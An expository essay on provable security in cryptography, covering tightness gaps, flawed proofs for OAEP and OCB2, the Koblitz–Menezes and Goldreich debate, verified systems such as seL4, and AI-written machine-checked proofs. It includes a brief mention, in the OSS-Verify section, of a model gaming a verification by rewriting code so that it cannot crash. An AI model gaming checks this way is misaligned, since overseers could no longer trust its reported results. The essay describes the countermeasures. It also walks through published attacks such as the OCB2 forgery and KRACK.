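Bellare and Rogaway had already closed the gap in 1996 by changing the scheme. In their Probabilistic Signature Scheme (PSS), the signer hashes the message together with a fresh random string. Whoever runs the reduction picks that string when producing a signature, so they can give the resulting hash a known root. Every hash that the forger requests can then contain y, so any forgery solves the RSA problem. In 2003 Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang showed that a single extra bit is enough if the signer always uses the same bit for the same message. One of the message's two possible hashes has a known root and the other contains y, so a forgery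 solves the RSA problem half the time.

| Scheme and proof | Gap | Guarantee for a 112-bit problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full domain hash, original proof, 2⁶⁰ hash queries | 2⁶⁰ | 52 bits |
| Full domain hash, Coron's proof, 2³⁰ signatures | about 2³¹ | about 80 bits |
| Katz and Wang's extra bit | about 2 | about 111 bits |
| PSS | about 1 | about 112 bits |

One extra bit probably does not make forgery a billion times harder, and nobody has published an attack on full domain hash that the bit would stop. Some of the gap seems to come from the proof technique. In 2012 Saqib Kakvi and Eike Kiltz gave a tight proof for full domain hash with small exponents and without the extra bit, assuming that a different problem about the factors of n is hard. Users can therefore choose between a loose guarantee from a familiar assumption and a tight one from a stronger assumption.

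### A bound of less than zero

The Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits, has a much weaker guarantee. It starts with a secret number, squares it repeatedly modulo n, and outputs the last few bits of each result. Taking more bits per squaring makes the generator faster but might make its output easier to predict.

An asymptotic theorem shows that if factoring is hard, taking O(log log n) bits per squaring is safe. The O leaves the constant factor unspecified, but people took the theorem to mean that 9 bits were safe with a 768-bit n, since log₂ log₂ n is about 9.6.

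Koblitz and Menezes put those sizes into the best concrete versions of the theorem they could find. One guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was below 2 to a large negative power, which is less than a single step, and for the other the limit was a huge negative number.

To see how a correct proof can produce such a number, suppose the reduction turns an attack taking T steps into a factoring program taking aT + b steps. If factoring takes at least F steps, then

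T ≥ (F − b) / a.

If a is far larger than F, the attack may take a tiny fraction of a step. If b is larger than F, the right-hand side is negative. In both cases the theorem is true and rules out no attack. It would become informative for a large enough n, because F grows faster than a and b, but the generator would also become slower. (A 768-bit n is unsafe today in any case, since a team factored a 768-bit RSA number in 2009.)

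The stream cipher QUAD, which encrypts data by combining it with a generated string of bits, had a loose security proof based on the difficulty of solving systems of quadratic equations. In 2006, its designers reported its speed for three sets of parameters. Yang and colleagues then broke the cipher for one set, solved the underlying equations for another, and showed that the proof guaranteed nothing for the third.

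### A gap that matches an attack

None of this shows that the Blum–Blum–Shub generator is insecure. But in *Another Look at Tightness* (2011), Sanjit Chatterjee, Menezes and Palash Sarkar described a gap that corresponds exactly to an attack.

One example is a message authentication code, in which two people who share a secret key use it to compute a short tag for each message. The recipient recomputes the tag to check who sent the message. Security definitions usually consider one key, but a real system may have a million users, each with a different key, and an attacker may be satisfied with impersonating any one of them.

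A simple reduction extends a security proof from one user to many. To attack an unknown key, someone invents keys for n − 1 other users, hides the target among them, and runs the program that attacks the whole group. The program forges a message for the target one time in n, so the gap is a factor of n.

The matching attack is just as simple. Suppose that keys are 80 bits long and there are 2²⁰ users.

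1. Obtain each user's tag for the same message, and store all the tags in a table.
2. Guess a key, compute the tag that it gives for that message, and look for it in the table.
3. If the tag is there, try the key on another message from the same user to rule out a coincidence. Otherwise, guess again.

Each guess tests 2²⁰ keys at once, so the attacker expects to find one after about 2⁶⁰ guesses instead of 2⁸⁰. With n users, the attack is n times faster than the best general attack on a single user, and a better reduction could not have ruled it out.

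Koblitz and Menezes list several encryption schemes that have security proofs for a single user but share the same weakness. In the example, making the key 20 bits longer would restore the lost security. Including the user's name in the data that each tag covers would also defeat this attack, because one computation could no longer test a guessed key against every user. Researchers have since designed authentication, signature and encryption schemes whose guarantees barely weaken as the number of users grows.

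Ignoring a gap also caused trouble for MQDSS, a signature scheme that its designers submitted to NIST's competition for quantum-resistant cryptography. They had only an asymptotic reduction, and acknowledged that it did not establish the security of any particular parameters. They chose parameters by estimating how long the fastest attack on the underlying problem would take, and claimed 128 bits of security. In August 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in 2⁹⁵ operations. Their attack takes exponential time, so it is consistent with the reduction.

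One cannot tell from a gap alone whether an attack like these exists. Koblitz and Menezes call a real attack the "nightmare scenario", and think nobody should dismiss a large gap until someone has ruled that out. But they also warn against preferring whichever scheme has the tighter proof. For encryption based on elliptic curves, a tight reduction shows that finding the key of at least one user, no matter which, is about as hard as finding a chosen user's key when everyone shares one curve, but nobody knows a tight reduction for users who choose different curves. Yet sharing a curve gives attackers a single target, so it would be odd to conclude from the tighter proof that sharing makes keys safer.

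### What a loose proof is worth

Damgård defended loose proofs because they exclude whole classes of attack. Koblitz and Menezes agree that they do, and say that this lets testers concentrate on other attacks and on the assumptions. The strength of this defence depends on how loose the proof is, since a loose proof may exclude nearly every attack anyone would try, or none. The original proof for full domain hash rules out any attack that takes little computation and forges signatures after a few million hash queries, assuming that the RSA problem has 112-bit security and that the hash function behaves like a random oracle. The Blum–Blum–Shub theorem does not exclude even a one-step attack at 768 bits.

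A second reply is that better proofs often come later, as they did for full domain hash, but closer study can also widen a gap. The designers of the signature scheme WOTS-PRF included a factor of 2⁶³ in their bound. Other researchers found a flaw in the argument for that factor and put it at about 2⁴¹⁶, which left little or no guarantee. Chris Peikert found a false assumption in the proof for another scheme, XMSS-T, and repairing the proof widened the gap by a factor of about 2⁶⁰. The designers of SPHINCS+, a candidate in NIST's competition, had relied on that proof, so their own theorem understated its gap until they corrected it.

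Designers can also enlarge the parameters until the guarantee is good enough. With the original proof for full domain hash, keeping 112 bits of security against 2⁶⁰ hash queries requires an RSA problem with 172 bits of security. NIST rates 3072-bit RSA keys at 128 bits of security and 7680-bit keys at 192, so the key would have to be several thousand bits longer than a 2048-bit key. Signing time grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so signing with a 7680-bit key takes about fifty times as long as with a 2048-bit one. PSS gets the same benefit from a short random string instead of a longer key.

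For some schemes, the extra size removes the reason for using them. HAWK, another proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme, lost about half its bits of security to an attack by an Anthropic model, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Doubling the key size would compensate, but Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says this would eliminate many of the scheme's attractions. HAWK's problem was a new attack, but enlarging parameters to cover a tightness gap has the same drawback.

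### What practitioners do

Standards bodies generally ignore tightness gaps when they recommend key sizes, as Koblitz and Menezes point out. They estimate how much computation the best known attack needs and add a margin. The designers of the lattice standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA chose their parameters the same way, although cryptographers often cite a theorem by Oded Regev to promote lattice schemes. The theorem says that solving random instances of one lattice problem is as hard as solving the hardest instances of another. Peikert called such results a "hard-and-fast guarantee". An analysis by Menezes and others found a tightness gap of 2⁵⁰⁴ for reasonable parameters. The theorem would therefore be informative at those parameters only if the hardest instances took a quantum computer more than 2⁵⁰⁴ steps.

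Tightness did influence the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, when it standardized Schnorr signatures. Daniel Bernstein had found a flaw in a thirteen-year-old proof that attacking many users was no easier than attacking one. He proved that the result held if signers included their public key in the data they hashed, and the task force made this compulsory. Koblitz and Menezes find this peculiar, because the proofs that Schnorr signatures are secure even for one user have much larger tightness gaps, which the task force did not address.

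Practitioners use concrete bounds when they are strong enough. TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web connections, limits how much data one key may encrypt. For one common cipher, the limit is about 24 million full-size records. The protocol's designers chose this limit using a security bound, to keep an attacker's chance of success near 2⁻⁵⁷. Servers that sign TLS 1.3 connections with RSA must also use the PSS signature scheme.

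### The factoring records of 2026

Even a tight proof shows only that a scheme is about as hard to break as an underlying problem is to solve. The rating of 112 bits for a 2048-bit RSA key comes from experience with factoring. Researchers factor the largest numbers they can, then estimate how much computation larger ones would take, using a formula for the running time of the number field sieve, the fastest known method for such numbers. Nadia Heninger, who helped factor an 829-bit number in 2020, explained in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that cryptographers need regular records to keep their recommendations up to date.

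That record lasted until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a challenge number of 862 bits. Emmanuel Thomé, another member of the 2020 team, told Scientific American in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that this should take roughly three times as much computation as the previous record. Lu used graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents, according to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with the company's model Claude. Weis (2026) published the two primes in *RSA-896*, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

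Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude had adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The mathematical method was still the number field sieve. By the sieve's running-time formula, a 2048-bit key is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder to factor than the 896-bit number (*Is RSA broken?*, 2026). At Weis's rate, factoring one would take about 10¹² GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs.

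For decades, the formula for the sieve's running time rested partly on unproven assumptions. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) describes papers from Google Research that proved the running time without them. The proof gave no reason to change recommended key lengths, because cryptographers had already been checking the formula against actual factorizations.

Factoring records can still overstate a signature scheme's security if forging is easier than factoring. In September 2026, researchers forged signatures for a 1024-bit RSA key without factoring it, using 1380 core-years of computation. Schneier notes in *New Attack Against RSA* (2026) that the method dates from 2007, is somewhat faster than factoring, and works only on signatures without padding or formatting. The attacker must first get the signer to take the roots of many specially chosen numbers. The tight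 proof for PSS addresses this danger by showing that, in the random oracle model, obtaining signatures barely helps a forger solve the RSA problem.

Factoring records also show only how much computation known methods need. In November 2026 Aaronson passed on rumours that an AI company had found a way to factor in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. On 27 November he added that the breakthrough he specifically knew about posed no imminent danger to any system in use. By the next day no company had published such an algorithm, and nobody had demonstrated breaking a real-size key, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026).

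## Two wrong proofs, OAEP and OCB2, and the dispute over provable security

Cryptographers have relied for years on proofs that were wrong. The proof for the encryption scheme OAEP had a gap that nobody noticed for seven years, though the scheme turned out to be secure with RSA. The proof for OCB2, an encryption scheme in an international standard, was accepted for fourteen years before anyone reported an error. Less than three weeks after that report, researchers had shown how to forge messages and read secret ones.

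### The missing step in OAEP

OAEP (optimal asymmetric encryption padding) prepares a message for encryption with RSA. Bellare and Rogaway published it in 1994 with a security proof, and it became the industry standard, replacing the PKCS#1 format that Bleichenbacher had broken. OAEP uses XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. XORing with the same string twice restores the original.

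1. Add a fixed number of zeros to the end of the message, and pick a random string r.
2. XOR the padded message with G(r), where G is a hash function. Call the result s.
3. XOR r with H(s), where H is another hash function. Call the result t.
4. Join s and t, and apply RSA.

The recipient reverses these steps and rejects the ciphertext unless the zeros reappear.

The specification is demanding. An attacker chooses two messages, receives a target ciphertext that encrypts one of them, and must work out which. The attacker may ask for the decryption of any other ciphertext, both before and after seeing the target.

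Bellare and Rogaway treated G and H as random oracles. An attacker who makes a ciphertext from scratch has to query G at r and H at s, since otherwise the zeros will almost never reappear. Whoever runs the reduction sees those queries, can work out the message from them, and can therefore answer decryption requests without the secret key. The attacker therefore learns nothing new from a decryption.

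In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Shoup pointed out that this argument works only until the attacker receives the target ciphertext. The attacker may then be able to alter that ciphertext, which someone else made, into a new one that contains the same r, without ever having queried G at r.

Shoup's example replaces RSA with a function that leaves s readable and hides t, but lets anyone XOR a string of their choice into the hidden t. Suppose the message is 1011, the padding is three zeros, and G(r) is 0110101. Then s, the XOR of the padded message and G(r), is 1101101. The attacker flips the first bit of s and XORs both H(old s) and H(new s) into t, which keeps r the same. The recipient XORs the new s, 0101101, with G(r), gets 0011000, finds the three zeros and returns 0011. The attacker flips the first bit back to recover the message, 1011.

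This function still satisfies the theorem's assumption, because nobody can recover all of its input. Shoup proved that such functions exist relative to a specially constructed oracle, though he could not prove that they exist without one. His result rules out any proof of the theorem that uses the attacker and the function only as black boxes, as all the published arguments for OAEP did.

The 1994 paper proved that OAEP had a property called plaintext awareness, and asserted that security followed. A 1998 paper defined a stronger property with the same name and proved that security followed from it, but called OAEP plaintext aware without proving that it had the stronger property. Both proofs were valid, but readers concluded from them that OAEP was secure, which nobody had proved.

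### A repair with a looser bound

RSA mixes s and t together, so an attacker cannot read s directly from the ciphertext. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2004), in *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, showed that this is enough to prove OAEP secure when it is used with RSA. To reuse r, the attacker must query H at s so that it can cancel H(s) from t. The query reveals s, which is most of the number that RSA encrypted. The reduction can calculate the rest by running the attacker on two related ciphertexts.

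Both runs have to succeed, so an attacker who succeeds one time in a thousand yields a method that solves the RSA problem about one time in a few million. The reduction also has to try every pair of queries to G and H. If the attacker makes 2⁶⁰ of each, that takes 2¹²⁰ RSA computations. This is more than the 2¹¹² steps that a 2048-bit key is supposed to withstand, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case. Boldyreva, in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP*, adds that the proof considers an attacker with a single target ciphertext, whereas real attackers see many.

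Shoup had already proposed OAEP+, a variant that is about as fast and has a complete proof with a better bound. He also found a fairly tight proof for ordinary RSA-OAEP with exponent 3, using an algorithm by Don Coppersmith, who had regarded it as a reason to avoid that exponent.

Nobody had to withdraw RSA-OAEP, but Shoup wrote that it was secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design". A correct proof would not have prevented the attack that James Manger published in 2001. His attack used error messages or timing to learn why a recipient had rejected a ciphertext, and the definition of security did not cover attackers who had that information.

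### How to forge an OCB2 message

Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004. It provides authenticated encryption, which keeps a message secret and adds a tag that lets the recipient detect changes. It is very fast because it uses a block cipher (a keyed procedure that scrambles a fixed-size block, here 128 bits) about once per block of message. ISO, the international standards body, included it in a standard in 2009.

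E is the block cipher with the secret key, and ⊕ is XOR. For each message, the sender picks a fresh number N and computes L = E(N). The masks for successive blocks are 2L, 4L, 8L and so on. Multiplication is in a finite field where addition is XOR, so 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L.

- Each block except the last: XOR it with its mask, apply E, and XOR with the same mask again.
- The last block: XOR its length with its mask, apply E, and XOR the result with the block.
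- The tag: XOR all the message blocks together, XOR with three times the last mask, and apply E.

*An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption* (Minematsu, 2018) presented a forgery that starts with one two-block message. The first block must be ℓ, the number 128 written as a block, and the second, M₂, can be anything the attacker knows. The sender encrypts the message as C₁ and C₂. The attacker then sends the recipient the one-block ciphertext C₁ ⊕ ℓ, with the same nonce N and the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂.

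The recipient accepts it every time. By the rules above,

C₁ = E(ℓ ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L and M₂ ⊕ C₂ = E(ℓ ⊕ 4L).

The recipient treats the single block as a last block, so it computes E(ℓ ⊕ 2L) and XORs that with C₁ ⊕ ℓ to get ℓ ⊕ 2L. To check the tag, it applies E to ℓ ⊕ 2L ⊕ 6L, which equals ℓ ⊕ 4L. The correct tag is therefore E(ℓ ⊕ 4L), which is the tag the attacker sent.

The attack needs little computation and works with any block cipher. If the attacker also sees the decrypted block, they can calculate L, and so learn one input of E and its output. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) built on this in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* to forge any message and decrypt other people's messages.

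### Why nobody saw it

Rogaway's proof had two parts. One showed that the masked block cipher is secure if nobody uses the same mask on both sides of E in one call and on only one side in another. The other showed that OCB2 is secure if its masked block cipher is ideal. Combining the parts required OCB2 to meet the first part's condition, and it doesn't. The forgery uses the mask 2L on both sides of E during encryption and on only one side during decryption.

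Minematsu found that the 2004 paper covered this connection with only a sentence about the intuition behind it. The definition of a forgery also made the problem harder to notice. Under that definition, the attacker's final message was checked after the attack was over, so the recipient's decryption of that message was not among the operations that had to obey the rule.

Other cryptographers had studied OCB closely but asked different questions. Some showed that the bound was tight by giving an attack that needed about 300 exabytes of data under one key. Others examined what happened when a careless sender reused N. In 2013 Kazumaro Aoki and Kan Yasuda published a security theorem with weaker assumptions and stated, also wrongly, that it covered OCB2. Inoue and Minematsu (2018) wrote in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that the proofs had led people to believe OCB2 was secure.

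Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu were rereading OCB2's security proof for educational purposes and hoping to improve it when they found a flaw. They first tried to repair the proof because they were convinced that the design was sound. At the end of October 2018 they reported forgeries, but thought that secrecy was unaffected. Two weeks later Bertram Poettering showed that secrecy was affected too, and three days after that Tetsu Iwata announced how to recover whole messages.

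In January 2019 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), the committee responsible for the standard, announced that people should stop using OCB2. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Authenticated encryption* (2020), the revised standard, omits it. Masking the last block on both sides would have repaired the scheme with one extra XOR per message, and Inoue and colleagues proved that the modified scheme has essentially the security that Rogaway had claimed. The versions before and after OCB2 do not have the flaw.

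### The case against "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes list OAEP and OCB2 among dozens of flawed proofs. Seven of the ten they consider most notable first appeared in the proceedings of Crypto or Eurocrypt, two leading conferences. Some of the errors did little harm, but others broke the scheme, as with XLS, a method for encrypting messages that don't divide evenly into blocks, which its designers withdrew. Since nobody can tell in advance which kind an error is, Koblitz and Menezes say people should assume the worst until someone shows otherwise.

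They blame working conditions. Researchers need many publications and write them quickly to meet conference deadlines, and reviewers have deadlines too. The proof is usually in an appendix that reviewers don't have to read. In 2002 cryptographers posted fewer than four papers a week to the field's main online archive, and by 2018 they were posting 24. Bellare and Rogaway themselves wrote that many proofs in cryptography had become "essentially unverifiable".

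Koblitz and Menezes also object to the word "proof" because it suggests complete certainty and something so technical that outsiders aren't expected to read it. They prefer "argument", which any educated person may question. Practitioners who hear that a protocol has a proof may see no reason to study the protocol further.

Their third complaint is that definitions leave out real attacks. For example, the definition of a secure signature by Goldwasser and colleagues forbids forging a signature on a new message. But with some signature schemes that meet this definition, if Alice signs her lottery numbers and wins, Bob can construct a new key pair for which her signature on those numbers is also valid, and claim the prize. In 2015 researchers found this weakness in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that identify websites. It would have let an attacker obtain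 a certificate for any site, but the developers fixed it before release.

Sometimes the proof describes a slightly different protocol from the one people use. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved the security of a method Bluetooth devices use to agree on a key. Each device sends the other a point on a curve, and the owner compares six-digit numbers that both devices calculate from what they sent and received. In the proof, this calculation used the whole point, but in real devices it used only the first coordinate. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker could set the second coordinate to zero without changing the six digits. Both devices then computed zero as their secret key a quarter of the time.

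### Goldreich's reply

In 2004 Koblitz and Menezes wrote that the theorem-proof paradigm was "of limited relevance" to public-key cryptography. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) called such claims "utterly wrong" and the critique reactionary.

Goldreich mainly argues that designers cannot trust their intuition against adversaries. Engineers can often rely on experience of how a system's surroundings normally behave, but someone attacking a cryptographic system acts after the designer has finished and deliberately creates situations the designer did not expect. Intuition is least reliable in these situations, which matter most for security, so only an argument that covers every strategy the attacker could use is enough. Goldreich accepts that published proofs contain mistakes, but replies that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often.

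He thinks many supposed failures of proofs are failures of definitions. Under one early definition, an encryption scheme was secure if nobody could recover the key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition. People proved theorems based on definitions like this, and when attackers broke the schemes, critics blamed the proofs.

Goldreich also accuses Koblitz and Menezes of relying on theorems they dismiss. They might accept a scheme because it has a proof, then say that a small change, such as leaving out one bit, makes no practical difference. The tight proof for Katz and Wang's signatures depends on such a bit. Goldreich asks how anyone can know that the bit is unimportant when the only known proof depends on it.

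The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Like Koblitz and Menezes, Goldreich dislikes the term "provable security" and wants researchers to state how much security a reduction loses. He is stricter than they are about random oracles, and would abolish the model they defend.

Koblitz took the argument to mathematicians in September 2007, in an article for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. One of his examples was HMQV, a key agreement protocol by Hugo Krawczyk. Krawczyk had removed a check that stopped a known attack on an older protocol, because it seemed unnecessary for his proof. Menezes found errors in the proof and showed that some versions of HMQV were vulnerable to that attack. Several cryptographers, including Goldreich, protested in letters to the *Notices*. Jonathan Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject cryptographers' proofs for falling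 short of the standards of pure mathematics, and Koblitz and Menezes later quoted the phrase with approval.

In 2010 they returned to the *Notices* to criticize proofs that assume contrived problems nobody has studied are hard. Goldreich gives much the same advice in his essay, where he prefers simple assumptions because people can judge them. Goldwasser and Kalai have warned that cryptographers might end up assuming that the scheme itself is secure.

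OCB2 supports Koblitz and Menezes's complaint that too few people read proofs, but it is also good evidence for Goldreich's position. The error was at a point where the proof gave a sentence of intuition instead of an inference. Years of looking for attacks did not reveal it, and two people found it by checking the proof line by line. With OAEP too, the search for an attack began with a missing step in the proof.

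### TLS 1.3

In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way the web protocol TLS combined encryption with authentication was secure, and told users that current implementations were safe. His proof left out the padding that real messages contained. Two years later, Brice Canvel and colleagues recovered parts of messages by observing whether a server had rejected altered ciphertexts for bad padding or for a bad authentication tag. The next version of TLS made the two cases harder to distinguish, and in 2011 researchers proved it secure on the assumption that attackers could not distinguish them at all. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson distinguished them by measuring tiny differences in the server's response time.

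For TLS 1.3, the Internet Engineering Task Force invited cryptographers to analyse drafts before it fixed the design. The work took four years and 28 drafts. Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee designed a key exchange together with its proof, and the new protocol's opening exchange developed from it. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues analysed a draft with an automated tool and found that a proposed way for users to identify themselves later in a connection would let an attacker impersonate them. The working group changed the design. The final version also dropped the older encryption method that had made the padding attacks possible.

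This is a much better use of a proof than certifying a finished product. When a proof fails on a draft, the designers have to rewrite some of it, but the flaw in OCB2 was discovered when products might already have depended on it.

TLS 1.3 still had a gap in the option that lets two parties connect using a secret key they agreed on beforehand. In March 2019, seven months after the protocol's release, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found that the option is vulnerable if Alice and Bob can each act as either client or server. An attacker can send Alice's messages back to her, and she completes a connection with herself while believing she has reached Bob. Researchers had analysed this option by hand and with automated tools, but their models had not allowed for parties that play both roles with the same key.

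### What a computer can check

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, including those in appendices that go unread. A checker would have accepted Rogaway's theorem only with a proof that OCB2 obeys the rule about masks, and no such proof exists. In 2011 Gilles Barthe and colleagues published a machine-checked proof for OAEP under Fujisaki and colleagues' assumption and corrected small mistakes in the earlier written versions.

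Readers still have to check what a theorem says, even when a computer generates or checks its proof. Koblitz examined a computer-generated proof from 2006 that was supposed to reproduce Bellare and Rogaway's result about full-domain-hash signatures. He found that it gave no reduction and formalized only an intuitive argument, using a theorem prover of 14,800 lines of code. A later machine-checked version of TLS 1.2 covered many details that written proofs omit, but it ignored timing attacks and gave no concrete bounds.

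The tools now handle schemes in wide use. In 2024 José Bacelar Almeida and colleagues published a machine-checked security proof, with concrete bounds, for ML-KEM, the lattice standard for key exchange. They also wrote two implementations and proved that both match the specification and that their running time does not depend on secret data. These results close much of the gap between the proof and the running program, the kind of gap that attacks on Bluetooth exploited. By the time the messaging service Signal announced a quantum-resistant extension of its protocol in October 2025, it had made machine-checked proofs part of development, and it reruns them whenever a programmer changes the code. Such proofs have taken experts months or years to write, though AI models have started to take over this work for software in general.

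A checked proof still depends on its assumptions. The ML-KEM theorem treats hash functions as random oracles and assumes that it is hard to solve a problem about structured lattices, of the kind that Anthropic's quantum algorithm attacks.

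## Verified software and hardware, from the VIPER chip to AI-written proofs

Engineers began proving theorems about chips and programs around when cryptographers began proving them about encryption. One of the first such proofs to be used commercially led to a lawsuit over whether the proof was complete.

### A chip sold as proved

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for equipment whose failure could kill people. Promotional literature described VIPER as the first microprocessor on the market with a mathematical specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". NASA commissioned a review, which Brock and Hunt (1991) published as *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

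The designers had described the chip at four levels of detail. The top level gave the effect of each instruction on the registers and memory, and the bottom level listed the logic gates. Proofs linking the levels would have shown that the gates carry out the instructions correctly. Brock and Hunt found the following:

- **From instructions to phases of execution.** A proof by hand turned out to be invalid because the lower description was wrong. It checked whether the previous instruction was legal, instead of the one the chip had just fetched. Avra Cohn, of the University of Cambridge, corrected the description and completed a machine-checked proof with over a million steps. The final argument for the chip did not use this level, so the only finished proof played no part in it.
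- **From instructions to blocks, such as the adder.** Cohn worked out what the blocks do for every instruction, but nobody proved that the results match the top level. The design team compared them informally and saw no obvious errors.
- **From blocks to gates.** Engineers simulated the circuits on more than 6000 input patterns, without proving that the patterns covered every case. They simulated the 32-bit arithmetic unit only in 4-bit slices.

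The specification also had gaps. VIPER halts if its memory takes too long to respond, but the top-level specification did not represent time, so it could not describe this behavior.

Brock and Hunt concluded that the evidence did not support the claim of a proof, and Cohn had already written much the same thing. John Kershaw, who led the project, accepted that the proof was incomplete but was confident in the design because of informal arguments, simulation and tests of actual chips.

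Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging among other things that the ministry had misrepresented the chip as proved. Charter went out of business before the trial, so no court ruled on what "proof" had meant. In *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote that the controversy involved a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of the word.

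The dispute did not depend on any fault in the chip. It also doesn't fit neatly into any of the five ways a guarantee can fail, because most of the advertised theorem was never proved.

### A finished proof and its assumptions

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a microkernel, does only what its specification allows, whatever the input. A microkernel is the small part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and keeps other programs apart. The proof rules out errors such as crashes and writing past the end of a block of memory.

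The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof and its supporting material come to about 200,000 lines, according to Donaldson (2026), a personal history of formal methods by a computer scientist at Imperial College London. Building the kernel took about two person-years and verifying it about twenty, as Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *Pre-QED*. Changes to the kernel also meant repairing the proof, which took around a person-year when the team added one feature to the way programs reply to each other's messages.

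Klein and colleagues published what the proof assumed:

- The compiler translates the C code correctly.
- About 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the machine are correct.
- The hardware behaves as its manual says, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.

The proof also doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing. In 2013 members of the team extended it to the compiled program on Arm processors, so it no longer depends on the compiler being correct.

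The guarantee has held up well where its assumptions hold. In a US military research programme, professional attackers received full control of one virtual machine on an unmanned helicopter running seL4, and could not break out of it. In 2018, however, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a hardware flaw that let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read the kernel's memory. The theorem gave no protection against this, as readers could have known from its list of assumptions.

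### Where verified systems broke

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are distributed systems, which run on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or machines crash. All three had machine-checked proofs, but in 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in them.

Eleven of the bugs were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system, the disk and the network. In Verdi, a large enough packet crashed the server. Chapar could violate its consistency guarantee if the network delivered the same packet twice. Three more bugs were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools, including one that could let a tool report success after the prover had crashed.

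None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols themselves, where unverified systems often have them. So the proofs had worked, and the remaining bugs were outside what they covered. Fonseca and colleagues therefore also knew where to test, and their tool could detect 13 of the bugs automatically.

The same year, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 that also exploited something a proof did not cover. A phone and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, sets a packet counter to its starting value, and sends the fourth. It then encrypts each packet by XORing it with a string computed from the key and the counter. Like a one-time pad, that string is safe to use only once.

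1. The attacker blocks the fourth message.
2. The phone starts sending encrypted packets.
3. The access point, having received no reply, sends the third message again.
4. The phone installs the same key again and resets the counter, so its next packets reuse the earlier strings.

XORing two packets encrypted with the same string cancels the string out, so an attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can read the other. The flaw was even worse on some Android phones, which erased the key from memory after installing it and so installed an all-zero key the second time.

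In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and that each side knows whom it is talking to. Both properties hold during the attack, since the attacker never learns the key. Their model did not include when the phone installs the key. Cryptographers had also proved the encryption method secure, provided that no counter value repeats under one key. OCB2 failed in a similar way. Both of its proofs were correct, but nobody had checked that the result of the first met the conditions of the second.

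### Turning tests into theorems

Few projects could devote twenty person-years to verification. Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would change this, because a language model can write proofs and it doesn't matter if some are nonsense. The proof checker rejects those, and the model tries again.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries, and published some of the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, OSS-Verify. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

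Someone normally has to write a specification before anyone can prove it. The project avoided this by using tests that the libraries already had. Many open-source projects take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs their code on huge numbers of random inputs and reports crashes. For this, each project supplies a harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. OSS-Verify converted 239 of these harnesses into theorems, in steps that Lim and colleagues set out:

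1. Compile the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a relatively simple instruction set. Include checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes, since otherwise they might go unnoticed.
2. Combine the program with mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and of a Linux process. Software then generates the statement that the program never crashes, and no person writes any part of it.
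3. Have Claude write a proof for Rocq, a proof checker.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the software generates a new statement about the patched program.

The last step lets the model cheat by rewriting the program until it does nothing that could crash. The project therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for auditing.

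The theorem covers every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million of these, too many to test individually. For each one, the program must exit normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system replies and however it lays out the memory. Some harnesses test for more than crashes. If one compresses its input, decompresses it and stops with an error when the result differs, the theorem also implies that compression loses nothing.

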